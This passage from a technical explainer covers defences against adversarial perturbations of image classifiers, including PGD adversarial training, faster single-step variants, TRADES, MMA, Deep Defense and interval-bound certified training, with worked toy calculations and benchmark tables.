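4. Move the weights against the average gradient of the batch.
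5. Discard δ and go on to the next batch.

In each full pass through the data, called an *epoch*, every image receives a new δ computed against the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. For handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each epoch, they ran PGD from only one starting point per image, because the next epoch would supply another.

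Only step 2 depends on the threat model. If the projection confines δ to a small region and lets the pixels there take any value, the same loop trains the classifier to resist adversarial stickers.

### One update by hand

At ε = 0.3, the attack on the toy classifier moves the stop sign from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7), where the loss is 0.744. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.525. The gradient for the weights is this slope times the attacked image:

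−0.525 · (0.3, 0.7) = (−0.157, −0.367)

The table compares the results of an adversarial step and an ordinary step, both with a learning rate of 1 and the bias still fixed at 0.

| | Before | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2.19, −0.88) | (2.16, −0.63) |
| Score of the unaltered image | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Lowest score within ε = 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
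| ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Either step happens to make this image safe at ε = 0.3, but the ordinary step only just does. In the attacked image, the second pixel is brighter than the first, so the adversarial step mainly shrinks the negative weight, which is the faster way to increase the distance, as shown in the previous section.

Part of the advantage comes from the adversarial step being about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary step, because the attacked image has a higher loss and a steeper slope. The rest comes from the step's direction, since an ordinary step stretched to the same length would give a distance of 0.35.

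The toy classifier also shows how a stored example can become outdated. Suppose the algorithm keeps training on the stored image (0.3, 0.7). A fresh attack would produce the same image for three more steps, because the weights keep their signs. After four steps in total, the weights are (2.51, 0.19). The second weight is now positive, so an attacker would darken the second pixel and choose (0.3, 0.1), where the loss is 0.380, compared with 0.346 on the stored image. Further training on the stored image would keep increasing the second weight faster than the first and bring the boundary closer again. In a deep network, the best direction for each pixel can change much more often, because it depends on all the layers above.

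### Why the perturbation can stay constant

Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although other weights would have led the attack to a different δ. The chain rule seems to require a second term:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂δ\*/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂δ

Here δ\* is the most damaging change. Computing ∂δ\*/∂θ would mean differentiating through every attack step. But at a true maximum, the second term is zero for each pixel. If a pixel's change lies strictly between −ε and ε, then ∂L/∂δ is zero for that pixel, since otherwise the attacker could raise the loss further. If the change lies at one of the limits, ∂L/∂δ may be far from zero, but a tiny change in the weights normally leaves the pixel at the same limit, so ∂δ\*/∂θ is zero.

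*Danskin's theorem*, from 1967, makes this precise. Suppose S is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and only one change δ\* reaches the maximum. Then

∇_θ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ\*, y)

The toy classifier confirms it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for a linear score with logistic loss, so the inner maximum has a formula. For a stop sign it is

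ln(1 + e^(−(w · x − ε‖w‖₁)))

Differentiating this with respect to w, without any attack, gives −0.525 · (x − ε · sign(w)). Here x − ε · sign(w) is the attacked image, (0.3, 0.7), so the gradient is the same as before.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same property as a limitation. The slope of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined, so the gradient used to train on FGSM examples does not account for how the attack will change with the weights. They also tried attacks that change smoothly with the weights, such as small rotations of the image, and included that change in the gradient. The benefit was smaller, perhaps because these examples were easier to classify.

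### What an approximate maximum loses

PGD finds a damaging change to the image, but not necessarily the worst one. The loss at that change can't exceed the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on the maximum loss it is meant to minimise, and the maximum itself may stay high. The problem can be severe with FGSM, the weakest approximation. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

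*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when an attack solves the inner problem only approximately, although adversarial training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly justify the method by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of changes around it, and that the theorem holds for that set. A weight update based on that maximum makes the network more robust to the adversarial example PGD found, but not necessarily to a worse one elsewhere.

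Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks contain *ReLU* units, which replace negative values with zero and therefore have a kink at zero. Such kinks make up a vanishingly small share of all points, and they assume that training never lands exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows for kinks. This version still requires at least one change that reaches the maximum. The paper shows that the wrong change can give a gradient of zero, in which case training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall.

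Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that a weight update lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any loss-maximising change to the input would lower it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. This can happen when several changes are equally damaging. The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but a step in the opposite direction may not lower it, because another change may become the worst.

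Two pixels are enough to show the effect if their values are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as is common. Let the weights be (2, 0), the image (0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.3. The attacker lowers the first pixel to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4. The second pixel has no effect on the score, so PGD leaves it at its random starting value, which can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4. Suppose this value is 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the update changes the weights to (2.08, 0.16). The attacker can now lower the score to 0.384 by setting the second pixel to −0.2. The update has therefore raised the worst-case loss from 0.513 to 0.519. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but does not remove it.

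Latorre and colleagues fix this by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as a search for the best weighted mix. In the toy case, the gradients from the attacked images (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.2) change the second weight in opposite directions. Weighting these gradients by one third and two thirds, respectively, cancels the changes to the second weight and increases only the first, which helps against both attacks.

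Exact ties are rare, but Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reaches many maxima with very similar losses, so near-ties may be common. In practice the effect seems limited. Latorre and colleagues report that their method raised robustness faster early in training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. Ordinary PGD training did better in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a very common design for image classifiers, and they write that current theory cannot explain why.

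### What the attack steps cost

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD training needs K of each for the attack and one more of each to update the weights, so it takes about K + 1 times as much computation. That is eight times as much for the seven-step CIFAR-10 attack and 41 times as much for the 40-step digit attack. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished classifier in the car still runs one forward pass per sign.

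*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) reduced the computation by taking the gradients for the weights and for δ from a single backward pass. The algorithm trains on the same batch m times in a row, each time updating the weights and moving δ by a full step of ε. It does not reset δ between batches. To keep the total computation at the level of ordinary training, it divides the number of epochs by m, so 200 ordinary epochs with m = 8 become 25 passes through the data.

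The attack is always slightly out of date, because the gradient that moves δ belongs to the weights from just before the update. Repeating a batch also risks a loss of accuracy on new images, and the number of repetitions has to balance this against attack strength. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Repetitions m | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33–35% | 816 minutes |
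| 4 | 87.83% | 40–42% | 800 minutes |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46–47% | 785 minutes |
| 10 | 83.94% | 46% | 785 minutes |

With eight repetitions, the network came close to the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached with seven-step PGD. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, still uses the method.

Wong, Rice and Kolter considered "free" training still too slow, pointing out in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that it took over ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, whereas ordinary training took minutes for CIFAR-10 and hours for ImageNet. They returned to FGSM but started it from a random point within the budget, which needs two passes per batch. Single-step training can suddenly lose all its robustness to stronger attacks, and much of the work since has tried to prevent that.

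Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 such methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs on the same network, a ResNet-18. A selection of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
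| "Free" training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM from the original image | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than the budget, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent the sudden collapse. *Weight averaging* keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison. LIET is half a percentage point less accurate than that version under AutoAttack and takes 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET reached 19.88% in 11,463 seconds, and PGD with averaging reached 19.77% in 28,573 seconds.

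The single-step methods may be less safe than they look. Pan and Yao saved the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a network that collapsed late in training was still judged on its earlier state. FGSM from a random start also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for PGD with averaging.

A method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other images. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested N-FGSM at ε = 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where it had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own single-step method reached 35.54%. On ImageNet-100 the two methods were much closer, at 15.52% and 18.56% respectively. They attribute the PathMNIST result to the images' fine textures, the small differences between classes and the unequal class sizes. LISA also has very unequal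 class sizes, so a good CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that a method will work for a sign classifier.

Like "free" training, SORA reuses the backward pass of the weight update. That pass gives the pixel gradient g′ at the attacked image, and the attack has already computed the gradient g at its starting point. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are equal. SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio

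sign(g)ᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

which is 1 in the linear case and falls as the loss surface bends. The largest step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v), with an upper limit of 2ε, and each pixel receives a random step between zero and that value. At ε = 8/255, the steps begin to shrink when v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 the limit applied almost throughout training, but on PathMNIST the algorithm kept adjusting the step size. Without this adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

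### Starting weights, budgets and batches

A developer who already has an accurate sign classifier can fine-tune it on adversarial examples instead of starting again from random weights, which can greatly reduce computation. With seven-step PGD, 100 epochs of adversarial training take as much computation as 800 ordinary epochs, while 90 ordinary epochs followed by 10 adversarial ones take as much as 170.

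Ten epochs may be too few, because robust weights can differ greatly from ordinary ones. In the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues, only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each removed pixel values below a threshold. Retraining only the last layers, a common shortcut in fine-tuning, could not change the first layer in this way. Building these features in by hand was not enough for robustness, as PGD still fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

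Adversarial training from random weights can fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, some learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. A common precaution is to raise ε gradually, for example in equal steps from zero to the full budget over the first part of training, so that the network learns to separate the classes before it trains on the strongest attacks. Small budgets also make the inner problem easier, because the loss is often nearly linear over short distances and even FGSM comes close to the maximum. Developers still have to measure robust accuracy at the full budget.

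No schedule helps if the budget is too large for the data. If the toy classifier must tell the stop sign at (0.6, 0.4) from another sign at (0.4, 0.6), an attacker with any ε above 0.1 can turn both signs into the same image. The lowest worst-case loss is then ln 2 per image, and the classifier reaches it by setting both weights to zero, which makes it ignore the image. For real images with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues give an upper limit of ε = 0.5, above which an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

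Developers also choose how many unaltered images to keep in each batch. Mądry and colleagues kept none. For ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) replaced k of the m images in a batch and gave the adversarial ones a lower weight λ:

Loss = (sum over clean images of L + λ · sum over adversarial images of L) / (m − k + λk)

When half the images in a batch are adversarial, the paper's λ of 0.3 gives them only 23% of the total weight. The formula lets developers set the number of adversarial images and their influence separately.

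Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch affects *batch normalisation*, a layer that subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both values from the current batch, and afterwards it uses averages stored during training. The 2016 paper recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet, but attacks shift the mean and standard deviation inside the network, so a mixed batch gives values that suit neither kind of image well. Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that removing the clean images from training raised robustness by 18.3% on ImageNet. Networks trained on both kinds of image also became much more robust when each kind had its own normalisation layers.

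*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) found a similar mismatch at test time between attacked images and the stored averages, which came from clean images. Using the test batch's statistics instead raised accuracy on attacked images but lowered it on clean ones. A car that classifies one sign at a time has no batch to compute these statistics from.

The attack steps need the same care. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) trains on clean and adversarial images together and reuses gradients as "free" training does. Training became unstable when the attack used stored normalisation averages while the weight update used batch statistics. When both used batch statistics, training accuracy became implausibly high. Batch statistics carry information between images, and the network could exploit this because the attack and the update used the same batch. The remedy is to shuffle the images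 into different subsets for normalisation, so that this information no longer helps.

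## How can a susceptibility measure become part of the loss?

Adversarial training changes the images but keeps the same loss. The alternative is to add a measure of susceptibility to the loss, so that backpropagation reduces it directly. Robust error, the share of images that some allowed change makes the network mislabel, is the obvious measure, but like the ordinary error count it has no useful gradient. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can lower the toy stop sign's score to −0.1, which counts as one error. Moving the second weight from −1 towards zero raises that worst score, but the count stays at one until the weight passes −0.857 and then drops to zero, so the slope is zero on both sides of the drop. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising such a count is NP-hard in general, even when no change to the images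 is allowed.

To make susceptibility part of the loss, researchers have replaced the direct measure with smooth quantities, such as the gradient of the loss, the distance to the decision boundary or a provable upper bound on the loss.

### The exact worst-case loss of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, as the previous section showed, the worst-case loss has a formula. An attacker can lower the score s = w · x by at most ε‖w‖₁, so for a stop sign the highest loss is

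ln(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖₁)))

Minimising this expression is adversarial training with a perfect attack, and no attack has to run.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles a common way of keeping weights small, which is to add a fixed ℓ1 penalty to the ordinary loss:

ln(1 + e^(−s)) + λ‖w‖₁

The difference is that the robust loss has its penalty inside the logarithm. In the fixed version, the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength λ throughout training. In the robust loss the strength of the pull is

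ε / (1 + e^(s − ε‖w‖₁))

This pull is close to ε for an image that an attacker can easily push over the boundary, and close to zero for an image that stays safe by a wide margin. In the toy case it starts at 0.157, but it would be only 0.014 if training had brought the weights to (10, 0). With λ fixed at 0.157, training on this one image would drive the second weight to zero and hold the first at 1.73. Limiting the first weight this way doesn't make the image more robust, because when the second weight is zero, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.6 for any positive first weight.

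Goodfellow and colleagues made the same comparison and called the fixed penalty more pessimistic, because it still applies once the margin is good. It is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it assumes the attacker can choose a separate worst change for each class score, when only one change can be made to an image. In their deeper digit networks, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

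Later tests found fixed penalties slightly more effective. On the task of telling a handwritten 3 from a 7, Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. On the same task, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports FGSM error rates of 43% with a strong ℓ1 penalty and 64% with an ℓ2 penalty, with an error rate of about 4% on unaltered digits. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) found that raising the ℓ2 penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 in LeNet, a small convolutional network, increased the size of the changes needed to fool the network, but it calls a high penalty "clearly not the panacea".

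### Penalising the slope at the image

A deep network has no such formula, but over a short distance its loss is roughly linear in the pixels. The highest loss within an ℓ∞ budget is then approximately

L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

An *input-gradient penalty* adds a term of this kind to the loss, usually the squared ℓ2 length of the gradient multiplied by a free coefficient λ. Minimising this term requires differentiating twice. The first backward pass computes the pixel gradient, which is a product of weights and slopes, and a second pass differentiates that calculation to find how the gradient would change with each weight. This adds roughly one extra pass in each direction per batch, far less computation than an attack with many steps.

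Related penalties act on the *Jacobian*, the table of each output's slope with respect to each input. According to *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018), Gu and Rigazio penalised the size of this table layer by layer. Cisse and colleagues' Parseval training instead constrains the weight matrices so that no layer can greatly enlarge a change in its input, which limits the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

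The approximation is accurate only near the image. For the toy stop sign, it gives 0.371 + 0.3 · 0.930 = 0.650, while the true worst-case loss is 0.744. In a deep network, the slope can change far more over the same distance. The penalty also shrinks when the network merely becomes more confident. Multiplying the toy weights by ten reduces the ℓ1 norm of the pixel gradient from 0.930 to 0.010 without moving the decision boundary.

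Zhang and colleagues tested the input-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez on CIFAR-10 and measured 95.34% accuracy on clean images and 0% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). This is weak evidence against a well-tuned penalty, because an ordinarily trained network in the same study had 95.29% clean accuracy, so the penalty may have been too light to change much. But Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) reach a similar judgement about slope limits in general. In *MMA Training*, they argue that a limit at the training images is often too local, that a limit everywhere is often so strict that it harms accuracy, and that neither had produced strong robustness by then.

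### Deep Defense: backpropagation through the attack

The distance to the boundary is a more direct target than a slope. Yan and colleagues estimate it with DeepFool and penalise images for which the change is short. Let ρ be the length of DeepFool's change divided by the length of the image. Their method, Deep Defense, minimises

sum over all images of L + λ · (sum over correct images of e^(−cρ)) + λ · (sum over wrong images of e^(dρ))

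The two exponents have opposite signs because DeepFool measures the distance ρ to the nearest point where the network's label changes, whether or not that label is correct. For a correctly classified image, a longer distance means more robustness, so e^(−cρ) falls as ρ grows. If the image is misclassified, a longer distance makes the mistake harder to undo. Minimising e^(dρ) shortens that distance by moving the boundary towards the image, so that the image can cross it. With more than two classes, the label across the nearest boundary may also be wrong, and then only the ordinary loss favours the correct one.

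The exponential focuses training mostly on vulnerable images. When Yan and colleagues tried a linear penalty, images that were already robust dominated the sum, and it was hard to balance robustness with accuracy. With their setting of c = 25, an image with ρ = 0.02 influences the weight updates 90 times as strongly as one with ρ = 0.20. For ImageNet, where the distances are much shorter, they raised c to 500.

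Adversarial training treats the change δ as a constant when it updates the weights. Deep Defense can't do so, because here the length of the change is the quantity to improve. For two classes and a score f, each DeepFool step is

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

Both f and ∇f depend on the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = vᵀ ReLU(Wᵀx + b) + b′, and the pixel gradient is W times the entries of v that belong to active hidden units. Yan and colleagues compute this gradient with a second, "reverse" network that shares W and v with the original. Each DeepFool round runs both networks once, and its output image is the input to the next round. Backpropagation then runs through the whole chain and sums the gradient contributions from all copies of each weight.

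The toy classifier takes one round, which gives r = (−0.32, 0.16), a vector of length 0.358. Differentiating the length gives slopes of 0.125 for the first weight and 0.250 for the second. A gradient step that increases this length therefore raises the second weight, which is negative, twice as much as the first.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the average ρ rose from 0.0259 to 0.0532, compared with 0.0305 after adversarial training on stored DeepFool examples and 0.0342 after Parseval training. Clean accuracy also rose, from 79.74% to 81.70%. One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the average ρ of a ResNet-18 from 0.00163 to 0.00243, while its accuracy stayed at about 69.6%.

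These gains are less impressive than they look. DeepFool was both the training signal and the main measure of robustness, and FGSM, the only other attack in these comparisons, takes a single step. The adversarial training used for comparison relied on stored examples, which soon become outdated. The results show that backpropagating through an attack can increase the distances that attack finds, but not how the networks would have performed against PGD with many steps.

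### MMA training: a separate budget for each image

Ding and colleagues pursue the same distance without differentiating through the attack. Let d(x) be the length of the smallest change that makes the network mislabel image x. Their method, *max-margin adversarial* (MMA) training, starts from the objective

sum over correct images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · (sum over wrong images of L)

The maximum switches off the first term for any image whose distance has reached d_max. The method uses only the ordinary loss for misclassified images.

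They prove that, for smooth functions, the gradient of d(x) with respect to the weights has the same direction as the gradient of the score margin at the nearest boundary point, with that point held fixed. The toy classifier confirms this. Its nearest boundary point in the ℓ2 norm is (0.28, 0.56), and since the score is w · x, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights at that point is also (0.28, 0.56). Dividing by ‖w‖₂ = 2.236 gives (0.125, 0.250), the same slopes as differentiating the DeepFool step. For networks with ReLU units the theorem is weaker, but it still guarantees that some direction in weight space both lowers the loss at the boundary point and increases d(x).

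In practice, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Separate the images that the network currently labels correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Attack each correct image with PGD, using the distance found for that image the last time as the budget.
3. Search along the line from the image through the attacked version for the point at which the label flips. Its distance from the image is the new estimate of d(x).
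4. If that distance is below d_max, train on the boundary point with its correct label. Train on wrong images unaltered.

Ding and colleagues also weight the loss on unaltered, correctly classified images by one third and the loss at the boundary points by two thirds. Without the first term, the loss became so flat around the training images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

They criticize ordinary adversarial training for using a single budget ε for all images. If ε is smaller than an image's distance to the boundary, lowering the loss at ε raises a lower bound on that distance. If ε is larger, lowering the loss raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink. On 500 CIFAR-10 training images, they found that 37.8% still had a distance below 0.05 after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, while others had distances well beyond the budget. After MMA training,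 20.4% had a distance below 0.05.

Accuracy under a combination of PGD and transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 was as follows, with ε in units of 1/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ε = 8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
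| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA's main advantage is that it still works when its distance setting is badly chosen. With d_max = 32, a distance that no known network reaches for most of these images, it gave a useful classifier. Adversarial training at a fixed ε of 24 gave one with about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, although raising ε gradually over the first 50 epochs brought clean accuracy to 58.36%. TRADES, however, had a higher average accuracy than MMA over all the budgets. It was clearly more accurate at the smaller ones, while MMA was more accurate from ε = 16 upwards.

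### TRADES: natural error plus boundary error

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from an exact identity. If an allowed change can make the network mislabel an image, then either the network mislabels the image already, or it labels the image correctly but the boundary lies within reach. Hence

robust error = natural error + boundary error

where natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. Its natural error was therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error was at least 28.31%.

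Both terms are counts, so each needs a substitute. TRADES uses the ordinary loss for the natural error, and for the boundary error it uses the largest change in the network's output that an attack can cause:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities and D measures how far two such lists differ, in practice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The toy classifier gives the original image a stop-sign probability of 0.690 and the attacked one 0.475. The divergence between the two outputs is 0.094, and with 1/λ = 6 it adds 0.57 to the ordinary loss of 0.371.

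The correct label y appears only in the first term, so the attack in TRADES searches for the image that changes the output most, whatever the label. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image. Unlabelled images can also contribute to the second term, since it doesn't use y. A network that ignores its input makes the second term zero, and only the first term prevents that outcome. When the algorithm updates the weights, gradients flow back through the outputs for both the original and the attacked image.

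For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a pair of terms like these bounds how far the robust error can exceed the lowest natural error any classifier could reach, and that no tighter bound of this form holds for all data. The practical loss follows the theorem only loosely, so a low TRADES loss does not certify robustness. It omits a transformation that the theorem applies to the first term and relies on λ to compensate, it extends the argument to more than two classes, and it uses PGD, which only approximates the maximum.

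The method was a clear advance when it appeared. It won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against some 2,000 submissions and reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The weight 1/λ determines how much clean accuracy the network loses in exchange for this robustness.

The second term of *TRADES* also drew two objections. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the term pulls the two outputs together even if the network mislabels the original image, which stabilises the mistake. Deep Defense avoids this with its opposite signs. MART, a successor to TRADES, treats correctly and wrongly classified images separately and adds a further boundary term for the wrongly classified ones. *THAT* (2021) objects to the KL divergence because, with many classes, labels with almost no probability account for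 most of the term, although they don't matter in practice. It compares the networks' internal features instead.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained all three methods under the same conditions, with ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Data and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
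|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.04% / 44.28% | 84.02% / 46.98% | 81.92% / 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.57% / 48.18% | 86.39% / 49.33% | 86.79% / 48.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.26% / 21.26% | 59.02% / 23.05% | 57.92% / 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.71% / 23.70% | 61.88% / 25.51% | 61.39% / 23.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50.33% / 16.42% | 49.95% / 14.80% | 48.05% / 16.92% |
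| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.78% / 18.79% | 53.96% / 18.20% | 52.06% / 19.31% |

The lead of almost ten points from 2019 has shrunk to one to three points on the CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TRADES is less robust than plain adversarial training. That fits the objection about many classes, but the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because TRADES does well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

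### Certified training: minimising a provable bound

All the methods so far depend on an attack or on a slope, and both can miss the worst change. *Certified training* computes an upper limit on the loss that any allowed change can cause, and minimises that limit. The simplest way to compute it is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each pixel with an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer.

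For a linear layer, write the input intervals as a list of midpoints m and half-widths r. The output intervals have

midpoint Wm + b  and  half-width |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

Suppose a small network sees the toy stop sign (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.2. It has two hidden units and subtracts one from the other:

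h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  score = h₁ − h₂

1. The pixels have midpoints 0.6 and 0.4 and half-widths of 0.2.
2. Before the ReLU, the first unit has midpoint 2 · 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and half-width 2 · 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so its interval is 0.2 to 1.4. The second has midpoint 0.2 and half-width 0.4, so its interval is −0.2 to 0.6.
3. The ReLU leaves the first interval alone and changes the second to 0 to 0.6.
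4. The lowest possible score is at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the highest is at most 1.4 − 0 = 1.4.

The lower limit is negative, so the method can't certify the image. Yet the image is safe, since the true score never falls below 0.2. The limit is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single image produces both. In a deep network, the gap between the limit and the true minimum grows from layer to layer.

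In training, the algorithm puts the lower limit into the ordinary loss, which gives ln(1 + e^0.4) = 0.913, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.598. With several classes, it uses the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the others. Each operation is differentiable at almost every point, so ordinary backpropagation works. Training takes only about twice as much computation, because the algorithm tracks two sets of numbers instead of one. Training also shrinks the absolute values of the weights that widen the intervals, so it tightens the bound as well as improving the network.

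A network trained on a provable bound may learn little. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes a CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained on such a bound, calculated by a different method. Its accuracy was 27.07% on clean images and 23.54% under PGD at ε = 0.031. Under attack, 87% of its correct answers stayed correct, compared with 54% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but it had few correct answers to begin with. Handwritten digits are easier, as the provably robust digit classifier mentioned earlier shows.

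Later methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP relax the bound during training. SABR propagates intervals only from a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP mixes the loss from an attack with the loss from the intervals. With either method, the training loss may be lower than the true worst case, so the guarantee has to come from verifying the finished network separately.

### Cheng's loss for a lane-keeping network

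Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, applied interval bounds to a network that takes a road image and returns the horizontal position of the centre of the car's lane. Because the output is a number, robustness can't be defined as keeping the same label. Cheng instead sets a tolerance Δ and treats any answer within Δ of the label as correct. The tolerance could come from a contract between a carmaker and its supplier, or from the variation between repeated labels. When Cheng's team marked the lane centre twice in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks commonly differed by 10 pixels.

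The intervals don't start at the pixels. Cheng picks a layer near the output, allows every value entering it to change by up to κ, and carries the intervals from there to the output. This gives a lowest possible answer A and a highest possible answer B. The *symbolic loss* is the average distance by which these two ends overshoot the tolerance:

½ · (overshoot of A + overshoot of B)

If the label is 350 and Δ is 10, answers from 340 to 360 are acceptable. An output interval from 335 to 364 extends past this range by 5 at the lower end and 4 at the upper end, so the loss is 4.5. The algorithm squares this number and averages the squares over the training images. With κ = 0 and Δ = 0, the loss is the ordinary mean squared error, so a developer can begin with normal training, then introduce the tolerance Δ and finally increase κ.

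Starting at a late layer keeps the bounds tight, because slack builds up over only a few layers, however deep the network is below them. The guarantee then covers internal features, so if the loss for a training image is zero, every image whose features lie within κ of that image's features produces an acceptable answer. No one knows which stickers or pixel changes keep the features that close. Cheng also notes that in practice the loss never reaches zero over the whole training set, and that the proof doesn't extend to scenes far from the training data.

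Cheng trained 20 networks in the ordinary way on highway images from the TuSimple lane dataset, then trained the best six for another ten epochs with the symbolic loss, at Δ = 10 and κ = 0.01. He then looked for the smallest FGSM step that moved a previously perfect answer by 80 pixels. In some of the six networks, a large share of the images needed a bigger step than before, but in at least one the difference was slight. Average accuracy stayed about the same. FGSM is a weak attack, and the comparison networks did not receive ten extra epochs of ordinary training, so part of the gain might come from longer training. Cheng calls for tests on more datasets and settings.

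### Accuracy and robustness as separate targets

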